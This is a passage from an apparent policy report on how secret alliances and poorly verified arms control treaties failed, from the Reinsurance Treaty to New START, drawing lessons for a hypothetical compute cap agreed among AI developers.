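Kuo (2020), in *Secrecy among Friends*, found that more than 80 per cent of alliance ties between 1870 and 1916 were partly or completely secret. Secret alliances were rare at other times. Kuo notes that conservative autocracies dominated this period, which counts against one older explanation, that democratic leaders use secrecy to get around opposition at home.

His own explanation starts with allies' worries about their rank. A state with several allies may not be able to help all of them at once, so each wants to know how it compares with the others. Public treaties make this easier to judge, because everyone can read the obligations and plan around them. If a state with a secret ally then signs a public treaty with another country, the secret ally will wonder why that country got an open commitment and whether the promise it received still counts. To avoid this,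 secret allies press their partner to keep its later treaties secret too, and the pressure grows with the number of secret allies.

In a statistical test, Kuo found that states with secret pacts were more likely to make their later alliances secret too. The result held up when he adjusted for alliances' influence on one another and for the bias from splitting multi-state agreements into pairs of states. He concludes that governments choose secrecy for its flexibility and can end up locked into it.

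Secret terms could leave even allies unaware of each other's commitments. Pribram writes that when Italy joined the Triple Alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary in 1882, its government did not know about the 1879 treaty between the other two. Italy therefore could not have compared what Germany promised it with what Germany had already promised Austria-Hungary.

Kuo's dates fit poorly with part of Bils and Smith's account. Two blocs and nuclear weapons could explain why states avoided secret alliances after 1945, but according to Kuo, secret alliances had become rare three decades earlier. They were also rare before 1870, when Europe had several great powers with shifting loyalties. Kuo's theory explains how secrecy persists and spreads once some states have adopted it, so each account may explain part of the pattern. The modern figures are also somewhat uncertain because, as *Veiled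 Vows and Bargaining Blunders* observes, nobody can count alliances that are still secret.

If secret alliances were common only from 1870 to 1916, most of Bas and Schub's evidence about them must come from those 46 years and from a fairly small group of governments. One secret treaty can also affect many observations, because it changes a state's odds against every rival for as long as it lasts. Even a very large dataset of this kind therefore contains much less independent evidence about secrecy than its size suggests.

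### The threat of exposure

A secret can also help two parties trust each other if one of them would suffer when it came out. In *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, Yarhi-Milo (2013) studies leaders who privately reassured an enemy, and argues that such reassurances can be credible if the leader faces strong opposition at home. Many theorists would expect the enemy to ignore them, because the leader gives up nothing by making them. But in her account, the promise gives the enemy something to reveal, and if the enemy reveals it, voters or political rivals may punish the leader for having dealt with the other side at all.

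The leader also risks an accidental leak of the talks. Someone who only wanted to deceive the enemy would have less reason to accept this risk, so accepting it is evidence of good intentions. Yarhi-Milo applies the theory to Richard Nixon's secret assurances to China's leaders in 1972 and to the secret talks between Israeli officials and the Palestine Liberation Organization that led to the first Oslo Accord in 1993.

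The prisoner's dilemma from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much exposure can help deter cheating. With a discount factor of 0.9, C needed about an 11 per cent chance of noticing cheating to deter A. Suppose the agreement is secret and C can also punish A by publishing it, in which case A would lose ten times what it gains from a month of cheating. The required chance falls to about 5.6 per cent. Exposure adds to the punishment, but C still has to notice the cheating first.

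C also has to be willing to publish. If publication would embarrass C as much as A, C's threat may be a bluff. The threat also loses its force after a leak, since A has already suffered the harm and C has nothing left to reveal. Reiter (2025) challenges the broader idea that states gain credibility by tying their own hands, arguing that they generally prefer flexible policies. If he is right, leaders will rarely choose to give an enemy the power to expose them.

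The threat of exposure protects only the promises inside the secret deal. In the example of the three developers, B could threaten to show C the private letter if A exceeded even the letter's higher limit of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That might keep A within that limit, but it doesn't help C, because the letter allows A and B to break the public cap. The threat could even weaken the public agreement by giving A and B a reason to keep cooperating against it.

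### From alliances to AI agreements

Bas and Schub measured disputes between members of secret alliances and states outside them, not whether the allies kept their promises to each other. Secret allies could have more disputes with outsiders and still keep those promises, so a higher rate of disputes is not evidence that secret agreements break down more often.

C's position is unusual by comparison, because it is an outsider to A and B's letter but a party to the cap. The alliance evidence suggests that C may misjudge how strong A and B are. That makes the cap more likely to fail only if the misjudgement leads somebody to break the agreement or leave it. Suppose A and B use their hidden advantage to demand that C accept a lower cap than theirs. C thinks the three are evenly matched and refuses, so A and B walk out. This could happen, but the alliance data cannot show how often it would.

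The secret also has to concern something that affects the balance of strength. A hidden compute-sharing deal would qualify because it changes the size of model that A could train, but a confidential price usually wouldn't. Whether a secret definition qualifies depends on how much extra training it allows.

On the other hand, a smaller misjudgement might be enough to end an AI agreement. In the territorial example, the two states could still settle if the losses from war were large compared with their disagreement about the odds. A company loses far less by leaving a voluntary agreement than a state does by going to war, so companies have less reason to stay when their expectations clash. C might also leave without misjudging anything, if it found the letter and realised that the cap binds only itself. Statistics on disputes between states do not capture this other way that secrecy can end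 an agreement.

Bas and Schub also left out public treaties with secret clauses. This is a serious gap for AI, where two companies may announce a partnership and keep most of its terms secret. Outsiders then know that a deal exists but have to guess what else the partners have promised. If they underestimate those commitments, as in the disputes that Bas and Schub studied, they are more willing to risk a confrontation. If they overestimate them, as some readers of rumours about the Triple Alliance probably did, they are less willing. It is therefore uncertain whether secret clauses in a public agreement make conflict more or less likely.

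## How did alliances with secret terms end?

Statistics can show whether disputes are more common when states have secret allies, but not why a particular alliance ended. The order of events in a single case can narrow down the cause. A party that left before it learned a secret can't have left because of it, but one that left afterwards may still have had another reason, such as a shift in power, a change in its interests or a better offer.

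The four alliances in this section are famous partly because they failed, so they can't show how often secrecy leads to failure. Some secret alliances lasted for decades. Germany and Austria-Hungary hid their 1879 treaty for more than eight years and stayed allies until they lost the First World War in 1918.

### Peru and Bolivia

In the early 1870s Bolivia still had a coast, and Chile disputed part of it, a stretch of desert rich in the fertilisers guano and nitrate. On 6 February 1873 Bolivia signed a defensive alliance with Peru, which then had the strongest navy in the region. Chile included the text in its defence when Bolivia sued it at the International Court of Justice (Republic of Chile, 2016). Each ally promised to defend the other's territory, but each could decide for itself whether an act against the other triggered that promise. Neither could sign a boundary treaty without telling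 the other first. An additional article kept the alliance secret until both agreed to publish it.

Many people knew about the secret treaty. The legislatures of both countries approved it. Argentina's lower house met in secret sessions to discuss joining it, and Peru gave a copy to Brazil's envoy to assure him that Brazil was not the target.

Chile, the target of the alliance, heard about it early. In November 1872 newspapers reported that Peru and Bolivia were negotiating a treaty and hiding its purpose, and many Chileans suspected that Peru was promising to help Bolivia against them. In December 1873 Chile's foreign minister, Adolfo Ibáñez, told the German representative in Santiago that, according to a report from La Paz, Bolivia, Peru and Argentina had agreed to unite if Chile acted against any of them. The following month he said he had received confirmation. Peru and Bolivia were indeed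 allies, but Argentina never joined, and Ibáñez had an interest in presenting Chile to a European diplomat as the threatened party.

Chile probably did not have the text. Even in February 1879, the French minister in Lima described the alliance to Paris as a five-year pact, although it had no end date and either side could leave with forty months' notice. Several foreign diplomats also believed it was offensive as well as defensive. Historians disagree about how much Chile knew. Sergio Villalobos argues that Chileans did not properly know about the treaty until 1879, while Mario Barros argues that they knew from the beginning. The evidence fits a middle position, in which the government knew about the alliance early on but had to guess at its terms. Chile also had a new president by 1879, whose ministers may have given little thought to five-year-old reports.

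The crisis began in 1878, when Bolivia taxed the nitrate exports of a Chilean company. Chile considered this a breach of the two countries' 1874 boundary treaty. Bolivia then cancelled the company's concession, and in February 1879 Chilean troops occupied the port of Antofagasta. Peru offered to mediate and sent a diplomat, José Antonio de Lavalle, to Santiago. Donoso Rojas and Nazer Ahumada summarise an account in which Chile claimed to know nothing of the alliance and asked Lavalle to confirm it. But Domingo Santa María, an adviser to the Chilean president, was certain that the alliance existed, according to *Mi misión en Chile en 1879 y anexos*, an edition of Lavalle's memoir.

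Lavalle denied the alliance at his first meeting with Chile's foreign minister. On 20 March Peru's president, Mariano Prado, admitted it to Joaquín Godoy, Chile's envoy in Lima. By Godoy's account, Prado said that Peru would have to side with Bolivia unless Chile and Bolivia reconciled or the Peruvian Congress released him from the treaty. Godoy concluded that Peru was stalling and urged his government to move faster. In early April Chile declared war on both allies, and they published the treaty.

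The treaty helps to explain why Peru joined the war, but a published treaty would have committed Peru just as firmly. It is hard to see the treaty as the cause of the war, because Chile had occupied Antofagasta in a tax dispute five weeks before Prado's admission. *El Tratado Secreto de 1873 y los blindados chilenos* (Bravo Valdivieso, 2018) nevertheless calls it the cause.

Secrecy did more harm to the attempt at mediation. A mediator whose government has a hidden commitment to one side is unlikely to persuade the other, especially after denying it. Italy's representative in Lima reported that Lavalle's denial immediately aroused distrust. Lavalle later argued that if Peru and Bolivia had published their treaty in 1873, nobody could have used it as a pretext for war in 1879. Publication might also have made Chile more cautious about Antofagasta, although by then Chile already suspected the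 alliance and had less reason to fear it, because its first new ironclad warship had arrived from Britain in December 1874 and ended Peru's advantage at sea. When Lavalle asked Manuel Pardo, Peru's president at the time of the treaty, about Chile's ironclads, Pardo replied that he had two as well, "Bolivia" and "Buenos Aires", meaning that he was counting on support from Bolivia and Argentina.

Neither Peru nor Bolivia defected. They fought together until Chile defeated their armies at Tacna in May 1880, when Bolivia withdrew from the fighting and Peru continued alone. That defeat ended the alliance, and secrecy contributed to its end only by making the war a little harder to avoid.

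### Germany and Russia

In June 1887 Germany and Russia signed the Reinsurance Treaty. Each promised to stay neutral if the other went to war with a third great power, unless Germany had attacked France or Russia had attacked Austria-Hungary. In a separate protocol, Germany promised diplomatic support if Russia had to secure the Turkish Straits. Only a handful of officials in Berlin and St Petersburg knew about the treaty or the protocol. Germany was particularly anxious to hide them from Austria-Hungary, its ally since 1879.

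During the negotiations, Chancellor Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador the text of the 1879 treaty. Russia therefore knew what Germany had promised to both sides, while Austria-Hungary knew only what Germany had promised to it. The promises were compatible as written, because Germany would fight for Austria-Hungary if Russia attacked and stay out if Austria-Hungary attacked. The promise about the Straits was harder to reconcile with Bismarck's other diplomacy, because in the same year he was encouraging Britain, Italy and Austria-Hungary to cooperate in keeping Russia away from them.

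The treaty was due to expire in June 1890. That March, Emperor Wilhelm II forced Bismarck out of office. Wilhelm told the Russian ambassador that he would renew the treaty, but within a week the new chancellor, Leo von Caprivi, and officials at the Foreign Office had changed his mind. One official, Count Berchem, warned that the treaty put Germany at Russia's mercy even in peacetime, because Russia could reveal it whenever it liked and damage Germany's relations with Austria-Hungary, Italy, Britain and Turkey. The Russians were willing to give up the promise about the Straits, but Germany still refused, and the treaty lapsed.

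Secrecy mattered to how this agreement ended because German officials were afraid of being found out. Nobody broke the agreement, and Austria-Hungary, which still knew nothing about it, did not bring it down. In Yarhi-Milo's theory, the danger of exposure makes a leader's private promise more believable. That danger can also make the leader's successors want to drop the promise, as happened in Berlin.

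Other explanations are at least as strong. Wilhelm and Caprivi hoped for closer relations with Britain, Russia's rival in Asia. German and Russian interests had also been diverging for years. In 1887 Bismarck had ordered Germany's central bank to stop accepting Russian bonds as security, which pushed Russia to borrow in Paris instead. By early 1894 Russia had a military alliance with France. Even a public treaty between Germany and Russia might not have survived these pressures.

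Berchem's fears were probably exaggerated. A newspaper close to the retired Bismarck revealed the treaty in 1896, which caused an outcry in Vienna but did not end the alliance between Germany and Austria-Hungary. The treaty had lapsed six years earlier, though, and Austria-Hungary would have had more to worry about if Russia had revealed it in 1889.

### Italy between two alliances

Under the Triple Alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary, Italy had to help Germany if France attacked without "direct provocation". The three countries renewed the alliance in June 1902. That summer Italy's foreign minister, Giulio Prinetti, secretly promised the French ambassador, Camille Barrère, that Italy would stay neutral if another power attacked France or if France declared war in response to a direct provocation. The two men also privately defined "direct provocation", the term on which Italy's duty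 to Germany depended, to cover only matters between the provoking and the provoked country.

Germany and Austria-Hungary noticed that Italy was getting closer to France, and their generals doubted whether Italy would fight. Neither country saw the letters, which France published only after the First World War.

When that war began, Italy could stay neutral without relying on the letters. Germany and Austria-Hungary had declared war first, so Italy argued that a defensive alliance did not apply. Austria-Hungary had also sent its ultimatum to Serbia without consulting Italy, although the alliance required each of them to compensate the other for any gains in the Balkans. In 1914 it was Austria-Hungary that kept secrets from its ally, because its leaders feared that Italy would leak their plans or demand something in return for its consent.

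Italy also had practical reasons to stay neutral. It bought most of its coal from Britain, and the British navy could attack its long coastline. So the secret agreement of 1902 may have made neutrality easier, but Italy would probably have chosen it anyway.

Neutral Italy then considered offers from both sides. It wanted the Italian-speaking lands that Austria-Hungary ruled, above all Trento and Trieste. Austria-Hungary refused to give up Trieste and would hand over Trento only at the end of the war. Britain, France and Russia could easily offer more, because the land belonged to their enemy. On 26 April 1915 they signed the Treaty of London with Italy, promising it Trento, Trieste and a large part of the Dalmatian coast, among other territories, in return for entering the war within a month. Italy did not leave the Triple Alliance until early May, so for about a week it belonged to two alliances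 that were at war with each other.

The most convincing explanation for Italy's change of sides is that it received a better offer. Secrecy made the change safer, because if Austria-Hungary had seen the Treaty of London in April, it could have raised its own offer or moved troops to the Italian border sooner. But Austria-Hungary's leaders knew that Italy was bargaining and had a fair idea of what it wanted, and they lost Italy mainly because they were unwilling to meet its demands.

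The Italian government also hid the Treaty of London from its own parliament, where many deputies favoured neutrality. The prime minister, Antonio Salandra, resigned in mid-May when he seemed to have lost their support. The king kept him in office, and after large demonstrations in favour of war, the deputies voted to give the government the powers it needed without having seen the treaty's terms. Italy declared war on Austria-Hungary on 23 May.

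### Germany and the Soviet Union

The secret protocol to the German–Soviet pact of August 1939 assigned Finland, Estonia, Latvia and eastern Poland to the Soviet sphere of influence, and Lithuania and western Poland to the German one. It also recorded the Soviet interest in Bessarabia, then part of Romania. The main victims did not know about the protocol, and some of them had their own non-aggression treaties with the Soviet Union. But a German diplomat in Moscow who opposed Hitler described it to an American colleague the day after the pact was signed, and the American embassy reported it to Washington.

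Germany and the Soviet Union both knew the protocol's full text, but they still disagreed about it. In September 1939 they revised it, moving most of Lithuania into the Soviet sphere and giving Germany more of Poland. Germany kept a claim to a strip of south-western Lithuania, but the Soviet Union took the strip when it occupied the Baltic states in June 1940. They settled the dispute in January 1941 with another secret protocol, under which the Soviet Union bought the German claim for 7.5 million gold dollars.

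Other disputes were harder to settle with money. In the summer of 1940 the Soviet Union demanded Bessarabia and Bukovina from Romania, although the protocol did not mention Bukovina. Germany objected, and the Soviet Union took only the northern half of Bukovina. That August Germany guaranteed what was left of Romania without consulting the Soviet Union, which complained that the pact required consultation. Germany then began moving troops through Finland on their way to Norway. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, went to Berlin in November and demanded that the troops leave, since Finland was in the Soviet sphere. The German side replied that it needed Finnish nickel and timber and did not want another war in the Baltic.

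These arguments were partly about the protocol's wording. It did not define a sphere of influence, so it left open whether the Soviet Union could annex a country in its sphere, or whether Germany could trade with that country and move troops through it. If the treaty had been public, the negotiators might have faced more questions about these gaps. But a published text would have been just as vague, and neither government would have obeyed a court.

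The timing also suggests that the disputes did not cause the break. Hitler told his generals to start planning an attack on the Soviet Union in July 1940, before the quarrels over the Romanian guarantee and the troops in Finland. He had long wanted to conquer land in the east, and he made the pact to avoid fighting on two fronts while he dealt with Poland and the western powers. France's defeat in June 1940 removed most of that danger. Germany's invasion on 22 June 1941 broke both the public promise of non-aggression and the secret division of territory.

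The power and the interests behind the deal had therefore both changed within a year of signature, and secrecy probably had little to do with its end. Secrecy mainly affected the countries that the two governments had divided between them. It also lasted decades longer than the pact. The Soviet government denied until 1989 that the protocol existed, and then condemned it.

### When secret promises overlap

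No party in the four cases left because it had just discovered a partner's secret. Chile reacted strongly when Peru confirmed its alliance with Bolivia, but Chile was the alliance's opponent, not a member. Austria-Hungary learned about the Reinsurance Treaty too late for it to matter, and it did not need to see Prinetti's letters to doubt Italy. Shifts in power and better offers explain more of what happened.

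Overlapping secret promises could still leave an ally with much less protection than it believed it had. Germany and Italy both worded their later promises to avoid flatly contradicting their earlier ones. Germany's duty to Austria-Hungary depended on who had attacked, and Italy's duty to Germany depended on who had provoked whom. Countries seldom agree on such questions when a war is starting. If Russia and Austria-Hungary had gone to war in 1888, each would have blamed the other, and Germany could have chosen whichever promise suited it better. Austria-Hungary could not have planned its defence with this in mind, because it did not know about Germany's promise to Russia.

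The private letter between A and B conflicts more sharply with the public cap because no careful reading can reconcile them. If C found the letter, C would have good reason to doubt every other promise A and B had made.

A single secret promise can also give the partner who knows about it leverage over the one that made it. Russia never used the Reinsurance Treaty against Germany, but Caprivi's officials worried that it might. The more secret promises a government makes, the more people can embarrass it. Somebody also has to remember them all and keep them consistent, and Caprivi did not believe he could do this as Bismarck had.

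### Promises that others never accepted

A secret promise often depends on the few people who made it. When they leave office or need colleagues to carry it out, nobody else may feel bound by it. In July 1905 Kaiser Wilhelm II met Tsar Nicholas II off the Finnish island of Björkö and persuaded him to sign a secret defence treaty without his foreign minister. Nicholas's ministers told him that the treaty conflicted with Russia's alliance with France, and he gave it up before it took effect.

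The Treaty of London had a similar weakness. Russia's new Bolshevik government published it in 1917 and disowned the tsar's secret treaties. The United States had joined the war that year without signing the treaty, and at the 1919 peace conference President Woodrow Wilson refused to honour its promise of Dalmatian territory to Italy. Wilson had called for open diplomacy, an idea that soon shaped international rules on publishing treaties. Britain and France still considered themselves bound, but they could not deliver everything they had promised without his agreement. Italy received Trento and Trieste but only a small part of the Dalmatian coast.

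A new chief executive could similarly discover a predecessor's side letter. Even if the letter were legally binding, the executive and the board might have strong reasons to end it, particularly if it would look bad in public. A partner relying on the letter would therefore want to know who else had approved it.

Wider approval, however, makes secret terms harder to hide. The alliance between Peru and Bolivia had the consent of both legislatures, and it survived changes of president in both countries. But so many people knew about it that Chile's foreign minister described it to a German diplomat within ten months of its signing. The Reinsurance Treaty stayed hidden for nine years because so few officials knew about it, which also left it with hardly any defenders when Bismarck fell.

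## How did poorly verified arms control agreements fail?

Unlike the alliances in the previous section, which had secret terms, arms control treaties usually have public ones, so disputes are mostly about what each party has done. These treaties can fail in four ways. A party can cheat without the others noticing. The others can notice but fail to stop it. A party can leave openly, even though the others could see that it was largely complying. Or a party can comply while the others refuse to believe it.

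A treaty can also stay in force without restraining a party that wants to break it, so its lifespan is a poor measure of its success. No member has left the Biological Weapons Convention in half a century, yet the Soviet Union violated it from the day it took effect.

### The biological weapons ban

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons, and that November the United States announced the end of its offensive programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that American and Soviet negotiators dropped the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site checks. States began signing the convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

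The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Leitenberg, the programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories, with a combined capacity of thousands of tons, were ready to make biological agents in wartime. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that some of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that the programme was classified more highly than even the nuclear one, because it was about to become illegal.

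Western governments had little evidence about the Soviet biological weapons program. A review by the Federation of American Scientists, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, describes American intelligence on the program as "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s. The best clue came in 1979, when anthrax killed more than 60 people downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. Western governments got much stronger evidence in October 1989, when the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain.

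By then the treaty had been in force for 58 quarters. If Western governments had had a 5 per cent chance of finding proof each quarter, the programme would have stayed hidden that long only about one time in twenty. With a 2 per cent chance, it would have stayed hidden about one time in three. One case isn't enough to establish the figure, but it suggests that the chance of detection was very low for a programme with dozens of sites. In the worked example earlier in this report, a 16 per cent chance of detection each quarter was needed to deter a party whose cheating would take an average of ten quarters to succeed.

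Even with a witness, the United States and Britain could not stop the programme. They asked the Soviet government to end it in March 1990 and, by Leitenberg's count, raised it up to fifteen more times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo papers show that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew about the programme but kept denying it. His successor in Moscow, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised to close it, then left the same officers in charge. That September Russia agreed to open its military biological sites to visitors, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Three of the sites were still closed to visitors when Leitenberg wrote.

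The United States had little to threaten the Soviet Union with. It had destroyed its own biological weapons and did not want new ones, so it could hardly punish cheating by cheating in return. It also needed Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and nuclear arms.

Inspections might not have prevented any of this, because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment. In Iraq, UN inspectors with unusually wide powers worked for about four years before most of the biological programme came to light, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the discovery to a chance defection. But regular visits would at least have forced the Soviet programme to hide better or stay smaller.

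Without checks, the United States also could not easily prove its own innocence. Zilinskas thinks that Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the Soviet programme, probably told colleagues that the Americans had merely moved their weapons work into companies and universities. Until mid-1971, American agencies used a double agent to feed Soviet intelligence a similar story. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that this deception did not influence the Soviet decision.

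In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), partly because inspections might expose defence and commercial secrets. Members are still discussing verification. It is one of seven subjects before a working group that had five negotiating days left in September 2026, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group reports to a conference in 2027.

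### German rearmament after Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men after the First World War and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft or poison gas. Allied inspectors arrived in 1920 to enforce these limits. British and French officials thought the supervision worked, according to Coe and Vaynman, and British officials worried in the 1920s about how they would check on Germany once the supervision ended.

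The inspectors could not see what Germany was doing abroad. Under a secret arrangement with the Soviet Union, German officers trained fighter pilots at Lipetsk from 1925 and later ran a tank school near Kazan. Zilinskas describes a third site, Tomka on the Volga, where German and Soviet units trained together with conventional and chemical weapons. These projects preserved German expertise in forbidden weapons, although the schools were too small to produce a large army.

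The cooperation became public while inspectors were still in Germany. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian reported on it, and a former chancellor, Philipp Scheidemann, denounced it in the German parliament. The German government fell, but the allies still withdrew the inspectors as planned, at the end of January 1927. The sites in the Soviet Union stayed open until 1933.

Adolf Hitler soon stopped hiding rearmament. In March 1935 he announced that Germany had an air force and would bring back conscription to build an army of 36 divisions. Britain, France and Italy protested, but three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy 35 per cent as large as the British one, far beyond the Versailles limits. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France did not fight.

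By this time the other powers could see the violations, so more inspectors would have added little. Many British politicians thought the treaty too harsh to be worth a war, and France was reluctant to act alone. Such reluctance can weaken deterrence as much as poor detection does. If the allies had a 90 per cent chance of noticing a violation but only a 10 per cent chance of acting on it once they noticed, they would punish 9 per cent of violations. If they noticed only 10 per cent of violations but always acted on them, they would punish 10 per cent.

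### The INF Treaty, with and without inspectors

The most successful inspections of the Cold War were those under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. The treaty banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but many of the banned missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night.

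Coe and Vaynman describe how the two sides agreed on inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors wandering around American factories either. In the second round of talks, the United States asked for continuous access to only one missile factory, where inspectors would use the kind of X-ray check described earlier. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, after concluding that their generals mainly feared embarrassment.

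By mid-1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15 and finally 10, or up to 185 over thirteen years. Inspectors also lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk and an American one in Utah. But in 1990 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had given dozens of missiles of a banned type to its East European allies before signing, and inspectors had never had a reason to look for them there. Still, neither side found the other secretly rebuilding a banned force while inspections continued.

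The inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, although the ban had no end date. By the American account, Russia began testing a new cruise missile, the 9M729, a few years later. The treaty allowed tests beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia used this exception to test the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, then tested it at less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each set of tests looked lawful by itself, but together they let Russia develop a banned missile.

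American officials raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of breaking the treaty in July 2014. Russia denied this. The United States said that Russia had begun to deploy the missile by early 2017. It gave six months' notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August, five years after the public accusation. During those years the United States protested, imposed limited sanctions and started research on its own missile, but Russia did not change course.

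Russia cheated after the inspections had ended, but inspectors would probably have missed the 9M729 missile anyway. The inspections had covered declared sites and the Votkinsk factory, while a different company developed the missile elsewhere. American intelligence found it without inspectors. Perkovich suggests in *No Losers* that the military balance had changed since 1987 in a way that Russia may have thought unfair. China and several of Russia's other neighbours had built missiles that the treaty forbade to Russia. The United States had a similar complaint, because it wanted such missiles in Asia to counter China's. By 2019 few people in either government defended the treaty.

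### Japan's exit from the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the main naval powers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, and no ship could exceed 35,000 tons. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to smaller warships.

Neither treaty provided for inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that none were necessary, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies and journalists could watch. In 1921 the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of any new battleship. Small violations were easier to hide, and some Japanese cruisers exceeded their 10,000-ton limit by a tenth or more. But the treaties still worked fairly well, and the powers spent less on large warships for over a decade.

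Japan ended the arrangement openly. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, Britain and the United States imposed the ten-to-six ratio on Japan for their own advantage. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio from the beginning, and they gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice. It walked out of talks on a replacement in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

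The notice period gave the other navies time to plan new ships, but they still did not know what Japan would build. In November 1937 Japan began building the battleship Yamato behind screens and with other elaborate precautions for secrecy. At over 60,000 tons, it was far above the old limit, and American intelligence was still underestimating its guns well into the Pacific war. Coe and Vaynman cite naval officials who believed they would readily detect a large excess. The officials were probably right that nobody could hide a battleship's existence, but Yamato makes it less certain that they could have judged its size.

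### New START

The New START treaty of 2010 limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. They also exchanged data, which mattered because satellite images can show a missile silo but not how many warheads the missile inside carries.

Inspections under New START ended years before the treaty's limits did. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), they stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia told the United States it was closing its sites to inspectors. *FACTBOX* (2026), from the Russian state news agency TASS, gives Moscow's explanation that sanctions and flight bans kept Russian inspectors from reaching American sites. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's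 participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said Russia would keep to the limits.

Russia's last declaration, from September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. After that, outsiders had to estimate. The Federation of American Scientists put the figure at about 1,720 in early 2025, but this is not evidence of a violation, because the treaty counted each bomber as a single warhead and the federation did not. The US State Department thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit at times in 2024, but saw no large build-up. The two sides could have investigated such a small discrepancy through inspections, but without them it became another reason for distrust.

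Putin offered in 2025 to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump never committed to this, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said Russia was "grossly" violating it. But Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, mainly argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. He pointed to China's growing arsenal and to Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover. Better inspections would have addressed Trump's complaint but not DiNanno's objections.

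For a while it was unclear whether the two countries had replaced the treaty with an informal deal. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a handshake agreement to do nothing drastic for six months. Ten days later, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia* (2026), the assistant secretary of state responsible for arms control said he knew of no agreement to keep the limits. Both accounts could be true, since doing nothing drastic is a looser promise than staying below the 1,550 limit. If there was such a promise, nobody outside the two governments could say what would break it. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two governments were not even talking about a new treaty.

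### Iraq and the difficulty of proving innocence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had no such weapons left when the United States invaded in 2003. It had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

Iraq nevertheless obstructed the inspectors for years. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the transparency–security trade-off. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The Special Security Office, which had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes, also guarded Saddam. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but anyone who inspected them would learn how to reach him. Almost all the obstruction happened at sites like these. In captured recordings,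 Saddam and his officials discuss whether letting inspectors in would endanger the regime.

American officials largely took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that Iraq has banned weapons. If Iraq would block inspectors 95 per cent of the time with weapons to hide but only 10 per cent of the time without them, a refusal raises the probability of weapons to about 90 per cent. But if fear of a coup would lead Iraq to refuse 80 per cent of the time even without weapons, a refusal is almost worthless as evidence, because it raises the probability only to 54 per cent.

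Iraq had also destroyed many weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, and later could not prove that it had done so. Because Iraq was known to be good at concealment, American analysts were not surprised to have so little direct evidence of active programmes. Coe and Vaynman say that the 2002 judgement that these programmes existed was based almost entirely on presumption.

They conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the war would not have happened. The last months before the invasion make this doubtful. Inspectors returned in November 2002 with much better access, including to palaces, and made hundreds of visits. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, but the United States still invaded within two weeks.

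American policy had also weakened Iraq's reasons to cooperate. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected ending sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 the United States made removing Saddam its official policy. In the model from earlier in this report, a deal has to leave the inspected state better off if it complies, and Saddam had little reason to expect that, whatever the inspectors found.

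### Did weak verification cause the failures?

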